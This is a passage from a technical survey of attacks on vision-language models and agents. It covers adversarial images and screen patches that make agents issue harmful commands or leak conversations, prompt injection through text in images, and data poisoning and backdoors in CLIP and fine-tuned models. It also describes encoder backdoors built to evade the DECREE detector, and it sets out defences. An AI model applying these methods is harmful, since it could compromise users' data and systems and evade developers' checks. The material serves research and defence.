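In Bailey's attacks, the attacker's text replaces the whole answer, so an attentive user could notice something wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, tried to keep the answer normal and add an unwanted command to it. Many assistants call tools by writing a command in a fixed format. If the format is correct, the surrounding software runs the command and removes it from the text on screen, so the user sees nothing unusual.

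The objective has a term for each of the attacker's aims:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\log p(y_{adv} \mid y, c, x+\delta) \; - \; \lambda_r \log p(y \mid c, x+\delta) \; + \; \lambda_i \|\delta\|$$

The first term makes the command $y_{adv}$ likely after the normal answer $y$, the second keeps the normal answer likely, and the third keeps the change to the picture small. The coefficients $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_i$ balance the three terms. Fu and colleagues averaged this objective over many requests and attacked LLaMA Adapter with full access to its weights.

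For two simple commands, deleting the user's emails and sending a short message, the model wrote exactly the intended text in 90 to 100 percent of cases when the user asked about the picture, and in 55 to 78 percent when the question was unrelated to the picture. These figures are the best of three attempts for each image, because some random starts produced a nearly perfect attack and others failed completely. Human judges found 77 percent of the answers to unrelated questions natural and reasonable, compared with 86 percent without the attack.

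Longer commands were much less reliable. The model wrote a flight-booking command exactly right in 0 to 44 percent of cases when the question was about the picture. The hardest command was meant to leak the conversation by making the chat window display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's words written into the image's web address. Requesting the image would send those words to the attacker. The model got this command exactly right in at most 10 percent of cases.

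That is far below the 90 percent that Bailey and colleagues reached at 16 levels. The two tests used different models, but a likely reason for the gap is that Fu's model had to give a normal answer first and then rewrite the user's words in the special characters that web addresses require, which is harder than copying plain text.

Refusal training offers little protection against these attacks, because sending email is part of the assistant's job, and whether an email causes harm depends on whether the user asked for it. Fu and colleagues therefore argue that developers' usual definition of alignment, which concerns values that apply to everyone, does not cover such attacks.

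### Patches on a computer screen

Both experiments fed the altered image directly to the model. But an agent that operates a computer works from screenshots, and an outsider usually controls only part of the screen. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patch covering about one-seventh of the screen would be enough for an attack, placing it in either the desktop wallpaper or a social media post.

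Their agent ran in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that use Windows. A program called a screen parser first marks the buttons and text on the screenshot and lists them in words. The VLM, Llama 3.2 Vision, receives the marked screenshot and several thousand tokens of text, then writes code for the system to run. The researchers optimized the patch to make the model write a complete harmful program word for word. One of the two programs they used exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

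The screen parser has no usable gradient, so the researchers ran it first and then optimized the patch on the screenshot it had marked, keeping the patch away from the marks. They also checked at intervals that the altered patch didn't make the parser add new marks. Because the screenshot is shrunk before it reaches the model, they included an approximation of that step in the optimization.

A patch computed for one task on one screen always worked for that task and screen. It worked in 31 to 100 percent of cases when the user gave a different task, but never when the rest of the screen changed. The researchers then optimized each patch over 12 tasks and 12 screens together. On new tasks and new screens, these patches worked every time when the model always chose its most likely next word, and in 75 to 90 percent of cases when it chose with some randomness. With a parser that wasn't included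 in the optimization, they worked in 24 to 98 percent of cases.

In another test, the agent had to find its own way to the social media site, which left a record of earlier steps in its input. The attack's success rate on new screens then fell to between 38 and 67 percent. This is a better estimate for an agent in use than the earlier 100 percent, but it still assumes that the altered post appears first in the feed.

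A patch computed on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth version from the same family. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a one-in-a-million success rate would compromise hundreds of computers if hundreds of millions of people used such agents. Some of those people would have to run a model the attacker had included in the optimization, which is plausible for popular open models but much less so for closed ones. The researchers also suggest that an altered post could spread by itself by making agents share it, but neither of their two programs did this.

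### One product photograph, from caption to purchase

A dishonest seller only needs to mislead a shopping agent about a product or bias it toward choosing that product. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 such attacks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change one image by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. That image makes up less than 5 percent of the page's pixels.

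Each attack had a specific goal, such as getting the agent to report a wrong price or put a particular item in the cart, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved it. The researchers used only tasks that an agent had completed without interference. They also started each test on the page with the altered image, so the results exclude cases where an agent would never have reached that page.

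In many of these agents, a small model called a captioner first describes each picture on the page in a sentence for the main model. Captioners are often open models that run on the user's own machine, so an attacker can use an exact copy to compute the image. In Wu's tests, 92 percent of the captions carried the attacker's message.

The main model then receives the false caption and a screenshot in which the product looks almost unchanged. GPT-4V met the attacker's goal in 67 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o in 31 percent. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o's rate was lower because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to untrusted text. When they instead wrote an instruction openly into the listing, GPT-4o met the attacker's goal in 40 percent of the tasks. The captioner therefore gave an attacker who could only change pixels nearly as much influence over GPT-4o as one who could add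 text to the page.

Without an open captioner, the attacker has to craft the image using other models and rely on the attack transferring to the target. The researchers altered the image so that its vectors in four CLIP models moved closer to those of a chosen text. When GPT-4o captioned each picture itself, 38 percent of the captions were false and 19 percent of the attacks succeeded. When GPT-4o saw only the screenshot, 10 percent of the attacks succeeded.

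The image's size was part of the reason. In a simulation, the attack succeeded in 55 percent of cases when the image was relatively large and no text described the original image, and in 13 percent when the image was small and such text was present. The stronger transfer attacks of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been tested on models that describe whole photographs, so their high success rates may not carry over to a small picture on a busy page.

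Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, studied attacks on an AI agent's choice between products in 200 simulated shopping scenarios. Each scenario showed a cheap item and an expensive one with their prices, and the user asked for the cheapest. They altered only the photograph of the expensive item, by at most 8 of 255 levels.

One part of their objective raises the probability that the model clicks on the expensive item. The other moves the photograph's vector away from its original value and towards the average vector of 500 photographs of cheap goods. When the attacker had full access to the models, Mobile-Agent-v2 chose the expensive item in 82 percent of scenarios and AppAgent in 79 percent, compared with 4 percent for unaltered photographs. On Mobile-Agent-v2, the first part alone reached 45 percent and the second alone reached 39 percent.

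In some successful attacks, the model stated the high price correctly but still called the product the basic option. Qian and Kang take this as a sign that the altered picture weakens the link between price and value. They warn that such explanations may be rationalizations.

The attack is optimized using the page layout and the product's position on it, which a real seller might not know. It transferred to GPT-4o in 41 percent of scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35 percent. These models are from 2024, and the test gave them one screenshot and asked for one click, which is much simpler than a full shopping task.

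Qian and Kang also compared image encoders. Success fell from 82 percent with CLIP to 52 percent with EVA-CLIP, 45 percent with SigLIP and 39 percent with InternViT. They call this comparison preliminary and descriptive and give rounded figures, so it is only weak evidence that the attack depends partly on CLIP. In another preliminary result, agents that read the page's underlying text instead of a screenshot still chose the expensive item in 13 percent of cases. This is odd because altered pixels shouldn't affect an agent that doesn't receive them.

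Neither study tested whether the photograph led to a completed payment. Qian and Kang ended their test at the click and made no real transactions. A purchase usually requires the agent to open the product page, fill a cart and confirm a total, which gives the agent or the software around it more chances to check the price.

### Letting the agent check its own work

Wu and colleagues tested two ways of using extra computation to catch such mistakes. In reflection, an evaluator model reviews the agent's whole attempt. If it rejects the attempt, it writes a criticism and the agent tries again. In tree search, the agent proposes several actions, and a model called a value function scores them to select which to take. Without either method, the attack on the captioner succeeded in 31 percent of tasks. The table gives the success rates with each method.

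| Addition | Only the main model gets the false caption | Both get it | Only the added model gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 25 | 36 | 8 |
| Tree search | 26 | 38 | 8 |

The additions helped when the checking model received a clean caption but made things worse when it received the same false caption as the agent. The evaluator then accepted more of the attempts that served the attacker, rejected some that didn't, and wrote criticisms that steered the second try towards the attacker's goal. Tree search has a related problem because it explores actions the agent would rarely take on its own, and a misled value function may select one of them. With 200 tasks, some of these five-to-seven-point differences could be due to chance.

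Written warnings did little to stop the attack. Telling GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over conflicting text didn't help, and paraphrasing the untrusted text only lowered the attack's success rate to 27.5 percent. Having GPT-4o caption every picture separately and overrule the captioner brought the rate close to zero, but this requires many extra calls on pages with many pictures. An attacker could also target the new captions, 38 percent of which were false in the transfer test.

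### Instructions a person could read

All of these attacks depend on optimization, but an attacker can also write an instruction in the image and hope that the model obeys it. This is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) treat instruction hijacking as a separate family from jailbreaks because the attacker wants to control the model's behaviour, whether or not the output is forbidden.

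Written instructions require no gradients or surrogate model, and they transfer easily because any model that reads text well can read them. The defences from the previous section mostly do not help here. A robust encoder helps a model identify what is in an image, but in prompt injection the model already does this correctly and fails by following instructions from an untrusted source.

The security company DeepKeep reported in July 2026 that it had made GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 follow instructions hidden as text in images. According to IT-Online, the company put the images in public code repositories and had a model use a repository for a programming task. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. DeepKeep says security scanners missed faint or distorted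 text that the models could still read.

This claim comes from a vendor whose products address the problem. The vendor gives no success rates, so we don't know how often the attack works. The basic mechanism is credible, though, since the highest success rates in *PHANTOM* also came from written text inside images.

The developers' figures below cover prompt injection in general and don't isolate instructions in images. The closest substitute is a test on an agent that operates a graphical interface, because such agents usually read the screen as a picture. VentureBeat reports results from one such test in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none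 of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

Results for browser agents are better. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and 8.0 percent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. New safeguards reduced this to 1.4 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, but only with a product setting called Auto Mode turned on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

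These figures suggest that defenses against written instructions have improved, at least in browsers. They provide little evidence about defenses against optimized images, which contain no written instruction for a safeguard to recognize.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Permission limits can work against both kinds of attack because they don't depend on what the agent sees. If the software around an agent won't let it send email, an image that makes the agent write a valid email command still can't get the email sent. Fu and colleagues recommend strict tool authorization for this reason, as a minimum defence while models remain easy to deceive.

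The leak attack needs an agent that holds private data, reads images from strangers and can send information out, so removing any one of these stops the theft. For example, an agent that browses unknown websites could run without access to the user's mailbox. Limits on sending also have to cover less obvious routes, since Fu's conversation leak needed no email tool, only a chat window that would load an image from any address.

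Many tasks require a risky permission, so the software has to check individual actions. Aichberger and colleagues propose, but did not test, a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. Since it never receives the screenshot, the patch can't influence it directly. The evaluator in Wu's agents, by contrast, could receive the same false caption as the main model. Summarizing recent posts doesn't require running a program that fills the computer's memory, and a verifier could detect that mismatch without any information about why the agent chose the action.

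Qian and Kang tested a similar check, called Verify-then-Act, in which separate software confirms constraints such as the price before the agent proceeds. The check reduced the share of scenarios in which Mobile-Agent-v2 chose the expensive item from 82 to 12 percent. Adding a robust version of CLIP reduced it to 9 percent, while robust CLIP alone reduced it only to 58 percent. The check also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages from 96 to 88 percent, so it blocked or spoiled some legitimate choices. An attacker might also target the software that reads the prices, but if the shop supplied them as data, there would be no image to alter.

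These checks work best when the user's request includes a specific requirement to compare the action against. A $50 spending cap stops an altered photograph from getting an agent to buy a $500 coffee machine, but it doesn't help when a seller alters a photograph to make the agent choose the worse of two $45 machines.

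## Poisoned web images in CLIP

An attacker who can't alter the images a model is given may still be able to use data poisoning, which means adding training examples chosen to change how the trained model behaves. If the change appears only when a certain pattern, word or object is in the input, the model has a backdoor, and that pattern, word or object is the trigger.

CLIP is exposed to poisoning because developers train it on images and captions from the web that nobody reviews by hand. Many VLMs and image generators reuse its encoders. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how few poisoned image-caption pairs an attacker needs.

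### Why a few wrong captions are enough

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which learn together. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images $a_i$ with their captions $b_i$ and adjusts both encoders to lower the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle f(a_i),\,g(b_i)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle f(a_i),\,g(b_j)\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle f(a_i),\,g(b_i)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle f(a_j),\,g(b_i)\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

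The angle brackets stand for the similarity of two vectors, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The first fraction is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks the right image for caption $i$. Raising both moves each image closer to its own caption and further from the other captions.

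Suppose the attacker adds a photograph of a dog to the data with a caption about basketball. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the first half of the loss pushes the photograph's vector in this direction:

$$g(b_i) - \sum_{j} p_{ij}\, g(b_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model currently assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$. For a correct pair that the model has already learned, $p_{ii}$ is close to 1, so the two terms almost cancel and the pair has little further influence. For the dog with the basketball caption, $p_{ii}$ starts close to 0, so the pull towards basketball is almost as strong as it can be. A wrong pair therefore has more influence than a typical correct pair. Since no correct pair contains this photograph, only what the model has learned about similar pictures counteracts this pull.

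The loss would fall just as much if the text encoder moved the caption's embedding towards the dog image's, which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis avoided this by pairing the image with many different captions about the target concept, because it is easier for the model to move one image's embedding than those of many captions. Correctly captioned pictures of basketball probably also help by keeping the caption embeddings in place.

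An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding the same small patch to many different pictures and giving them all captions about the target concept. The patch is the main thing these pictures have in common, and it doesn't appear in the clean data, so the model learns to associate it with the concept. Nightshade, which attacks image generators, also relies on mismatched images and captions.

### Three images or three hundred

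Carlini and Terzis ran most of their tests on Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3 million captioned web images. They trained CLIP models on poisoned copies of the set, then used each model to classify pictures by finding which of 1,000 category descriptions had the vector closest to the picture's.

The single-image attack targeted one picture and one wrong category, both chosen at random, and succeeded if the trained model put that picture in that category. The backdoor attack succeeded if the model put new pictures carrying the patch in the target category. The single-image attack was repeated on a set of 15 million images from YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs.

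| Attack | Training images | Poisoned images | Share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Single image | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Backdoor patch | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |

Three poisoned images in a training set of 3,000,000, or 0.0001 percent, can change the model's answer for one picture chosen in advance. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01 percent, the attacker can change the model's answer for any picture by adding a patch to it.

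The patch covered about half a percent of the picture. The image encoder's embeddings of two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both pictures had the patch. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

The backdoor was less reliable when the researchers trained a separate classifier on the encoder's vectors. Sometimes the patch failed against this classifier even though it still worked when images were classified by comparing the encoder's vectors with category descriptions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Many systems that reuse CLIP train another component on top of it, so an attack that succeeds 50 percent of the time in CLIP may have a different success rate in those systems.

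### Whether more clean data dilutes the poison

CLIP's training sets have grown far beyond 3 million images. Larger sets are harder to poison if an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, but they offer little protection if a fixed number of images is enough.

Carlini and Terzis tested whether clean data dilutes the poison by keeping the number of poisoned images constant and varying the number of clean ones. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 or 3 million examples. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million examples and weakened at 2 and 3 million. More clean data can therefore dilute the poison, but only when the number of poisoned images is near the minimum the attack needs. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked erratically at 5 million and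 worked consistently at 30 million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues later found a similar pattern in text models, on a much larger scale, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to add a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

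In its summary, Anthropic limits this result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

The result also doesn't establish a constant number of poisoned samples for images. The researchers trained no model on images, and their text models learned to predict the next word, whereas CLIP learns by comparing the image-caption pairs in a batch. The counts aren't comparable either. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes over their data, so 300 poisoned images appeared about 9,000 times in training.

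The evidence from CLIP is mixed on whether larger datasets require more poisoned images. The backdoor test with 300 images supports a roughly constant number, at least up to 3 million examples. But in the single-image attack, 15 poisoned images among 15 million succeeded half as often as 3 among 3 million, which suggests that the required number grew with the dataset. This comparison is inconclusive because the two datasets contain different kinds of captions and the rates come from only 32 trained models. None of these studies measured the minimum number for a dataset of billions of images.

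### Buying a place in the dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can poison a dataset by buying expired domain names, which is more dependable than posting bad images online and hoping that someone collects them. For storage, privacy and copyright reasons, the maintainers of large image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses, often years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one decides which pictures the downloader gets from it.

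The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain about 400 million and 700 million images, for 60 dollars. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day of its release because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domain names had expired by then.

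To see whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domain names from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no images but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

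The captions are part of the published list, so an attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions. The attacker has to find captions that already mention the target concept and replace their images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using captions whose images were hosted on domains worth at most $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained one CLIP model on the result.

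The model put the chosen picture in the wrong category for six of ten targets. In a second test, the attack made the CLIP-based safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe for nine of ten targets. With so few targets, the rates are rough. Both tests targeted single pictures, so they don't show that an attacker could plant a patch backdoor this way. Still, they make the 2021 result much more worrying, because the dataset in these tests was over 100 times larger and the attacker had no control over the captions.

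Crowdsourced text has a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the copy will keep the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the live site. The researchers estimated that such edits could reach 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles, though they expected limits on editing to prevent an attack of that size.

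### Checking the files

The standard defence against a swapped picture is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hash of each original picture, and the downloader discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check them to the most popular download tool.

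The hash check stops the expired-website attack completely, but it also discards harmless images that a website has resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose about 60 percent of the images still online. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason, and three datasets released after the paper first came out included no hashes.

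A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can alter an image so that its hash still matches the original's, in effect creating an adversarial example against the hash. No hash helps if the image was already malicious when the maintainer recorded its hash.

### Filtering pairs and changing the training

Filters can catch some poisoned pictures by comparing them with their captions. LAION's maintainers used CLIP to remove pairs that matched poorly, which should remove many pictures of dogs labelled as basketballs. But they did this before publishing the list, and an attacker who buys a domain name swaps the picture afterwards. A developer would have to run the filter again on the downloaded files, preferably with an encoder that was not trained on the same poisoned data. Removing duplicates helps even less, since Carlini and Terzis found that slightly altered copies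 of a picture poison the model equally well.

One suggested defense is to look for poisoned examples by how the model learns them, which had worked in another kind of training. But according to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), in contrastive learning without labels the loss on poisoned examples tends to fall about as fast as the loss on clean ones. The model learns the real content of a poisoned picture along with the trigger, so learning speed doesn't show which pictures are poisoned.

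The vectors themselves may be more useful for detecting poisoned examples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoned examples have sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, and that standard outlier detection methods can find them. They reported that a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions takes about 15 minutes to clean on four data-centre processors. They also found that Conceptual Captions itself contained an accidental backdoor, which a popular public CLIP model had learned.

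Training can also be made less dependent on any single caption. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman proposed RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of random captions. Every few passes through the data, it matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own. A dog photo captioned as a basketball then usually gets a caption about dogs, which undoes some of the false association before it becomes strong.

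The researchers reported that RoCLIP lowered the success rate of single-image attacks from 93.75 to 12.5 percent and of backdoor attacks to zero, while the model stayed about as accurate at classifying pictures from descriptions alone. Both percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so they may come from as few as 16 target pictures. The same team's later method, SafeCLIP, first trains the encoders without comparing images to captions, then uses captions only from pairs that seem to match. In the team's tests, it reduced the success rate of both kinds of attack to zero. An attacker who knows the defence might do better, as with the cleaning filters for adversarial images.

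### One altered encoder in many models

These defences protect the training data, but an attacker can also alter a trained encoder. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks through pretraining data and through changes to the model itself. Attacks on the model can spread widely because encoders are expensive to train, so VLM developers usually download one and often leave its weights unchanged.

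Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, studied an attacker who plants a backdoor in a public encoder and publishes the altered copy. Their method, BadVision, aims to make any vision-language model that uses the copy respond to an image containing the trigger by describing a different picture, chosen by the attacker.

The trigger is faint noise of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the same noise has to work on every picture. The researchers first optimize it on the original encoder $f$, so that it already moves pictures towards the target. Then they fine-tune a copy $f'$ on 5,000 ordinary pictures, minimizing:

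$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big[\cos\big(f'(x+\Delta),\, f(x_{tar})\big) + \lambda_1 \cos\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big) + \lambda_2 \cos\big(f'(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term moves the vector of any picture $x$ with the trigger $\Delta$ towards that of the target picture $x_{tar}$. The second keeps the vectors of ordinary pictures close to their original values, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance.

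The third term hides the backdoor from a detector called DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that gives different pictures similar vectors. Such a pattern is usually much easier to find in a backdoored encoder than in a clean one. During fine-tuning, the researchers keep generating such patterns $\delta$ and train the encoder to respond to them as the original encoder would. This closely resembles the adversarial training in FARE, but here it helps the attacker avoid detection.

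The researchers tested the altered encoders in LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, and MiniGPT-4, which uses the EVA encoder. The table gives the range of success rates, in percent, across five sets of pictures. A caption counts as a success if it mentions the target's main content.

| Method | CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | EVA in MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal noise, encoder unchanged | 10–53 | 0–3 |
| BadEncoder, an earlier backdoor | 0–4 | 99–100 |
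| BadVision | 100 | 98–99 |

Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points on eight benchmarks. DECREE detected BadEncoder in both encoders but gave encoders backdoored with BadVision scores close to those of clean ones, because BadVision was designed to evade this kind of detection.

The backdoor also carried over from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version without further training, and still worked every time. The attack avoids the transfer problem that limited the jailbreak images because the victim installs the encoder for which the attacker made the trigger, so the trigger doesn't have to work on an unfamiliar encoder.

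Liu and Zhang also tested whether poisoned captions could produce the same effect. They used Carlini and Terzis's method to plant a backdoor in two CLIP encoders and measured how much this raised the similarity between the target picture and pictures with the trigger. On one set of test pictures, the similarity rose from 0.120 to 0.126 in one encoder and from 0.232 to 0.265 in the other. They argue that a caption is too coarse to convey a particular picture's details, and that a VLM uses much longer internal vectors than the short ones CLIP compares with captions.

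The comparison puts the older attack at a slight disadvantage because that attack was designed to make a picture resemble a concept, not one specific photograph. Caption poisoning might still make a VLM name the wrong object, and the similarity scores can't rule that out. But the experiment shows that an attacker who can only place images on the web has much less control over a VLM than one who can change its encoder.

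The attack on the encoder works only if a developer installs the altered copy, so downloading the weights from the original publisher and checking their hash would prevent it. The hash check would not catch a backdoor added later by fine-tuning the complete VLM on poisoned examples.

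## Hidden triggers added when a vision-language model is fine-tuned

Developers usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train a VLM from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, each with an image, an instruction and the desired answer. These examples often come from public collections or from customers who upload their own data, so an outsider may be able to slip some in.

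*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark for measuring what such an outsider can achieve. Its researchers ran 12 attacks on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the main tests they mixed about 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a share of roughly 1 percent. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the language model and the connector on the mixture, as developers commonly do:

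$$\min_{\Psi}\; \sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_c} -\log p_\Psi(y\mid x,I) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_b} -\log p_\Psi(y\mid x,I)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the instruction, $y$ the answer and $\Psi$ the weights that training adjusts. $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_b$ the poisoned data. If the attacker can only supply data, $\lambda$ is 1, because the developer's software treats a poisoned example like any other. An attacker who runs the training can raise $\lambda$ or add terms.

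An attacker who adds a hidden trigger during fine-tuning writes the answer that the model learns to give. This allows a much wider range of effects than in CLIP, where an attacker could only change which images and captions had similar vectors.

### Five effects and two measures

The benchmark covers five effects. The table describes what the model does when the trigger is present and what the researchers counted as a success.

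| Effect | Behaviour with the trigger | Counted as a success if |
|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | Declines a harmless request | The answer is exactly the attacker's refusal sentence |
| Inserted text | Answers normally, then adds a sentence | The answer ends with exactly that sentence |
| Jailbreak | Carries out a harmful request | The answer opens the way the poisoned answers did |
| Swapped concept | Calls a car a banana | "Banana" appears where "car" belongs |
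| Replaced perception | Describes every picture as the Mona Lisa | The answer names the painting |

The researchers measured how often each effect appeared with the trigger, to see how reliably the backdoor worked, and how often it appeared without the trigger, when it shouldn't. For a well-hidden backdoor, the first rate is high and the second is close to zero.

Other backdoors expose private training data or, like BadVLMDriver, use a physical object to mislead a driving model. Later sections cover both.

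### Words work better than patches

The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. The simplest text attack adds one unusual word to the instruction. The simplest image attack adds a small square of noise at a random position, and another image attack blends a faint copy of a second picture into the whole image. VL-Trojan combines an optimized patch with a short string of letters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed when the trigger is present, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

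| Trigger | Forced refusal | Inserted text | Jailbreak | Swapped concept | Replaced perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Blended image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| VL-Trojan | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 68.3 / 55.9 | 98.6 / 98.1 |

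When the attack aimed to force a refusal, the word trigger worked almost every time on both models, while the patch never worked on LLaVA and worked 5.2 percent of the time on Qwen. The blended image worked nearly as often as the word on LLaVA, but only 64.3 percent of the time on Qwen. The researchers suggest that models learn large changes to an image more easily than small ones because they can recognize a large change from only part of the picture.

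A rare word also reaches the language model more directly than a patch does, as a distinct input that hardly ever occurs in the clean data. A patch first passes through an encoder that fine-tuning doesn't change, and the encoder's vectors mix the patch with its surroundings.

Swapping one concept for another was the hardest effect to produce, even when the trigger was a word. The model has to write a sensible answer about the actual picture while changing one thing in that answer, which is harder than repeating a memorized sentence. Bailey and colleagues found a similar gap with their optimized images, which made the model output a fixed sentence more easily than they made it copy the user's text.

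The patch that failed can still work on VLMs if more examples are poisoned. With about 1,000 poisoned examples, a 5 percent poisoning rate, it caused forced refusals on LLaVA in 99.0 percent of cases and jailbreaks in 99.7 percent, but it reached only 71.7 percent for swapped concepts and 65.4 percent for replaced perception. A faint wave pattern across the whole image also improved, from 0 to 98.8 percent for forced refusals. It apparently just needed more poisoned examples, although the researchers had taken its failure at 1 percent as a sign that the models resist such patterns.

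The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, also poisoned at a rate of 5 percent, but with 5,000 clean examples this came to only 250 poisoned ones. A small white square in a fixed corner triggered the backdoor in less than 3 percent of cases on all four models they tested. A square at a random position reached about 80 percent on Qwen2-VL-7B with one dataset and less than 1 percent with another, possibly because 250 examples is close to the minimum needed. This would fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a text model takes a nearly constant number of documents. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies that used a 5 percent rate had different patches and training methods.

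### When the trigger has two parts

An attacker might want a trigger with two parts, a word and a patch, so that nobody sets it off by accident. *BackdoorVLM* found that the models it tested responded mostly to the text. After training on poisoned examples that always contained both parts of the VL-Trojan trigger, the text alone caused forced refusals in 100 percent of cases on both models, and the patch alone caused none. The text was enough to predict the answer, so the models could fit the training examples without learning the patch.

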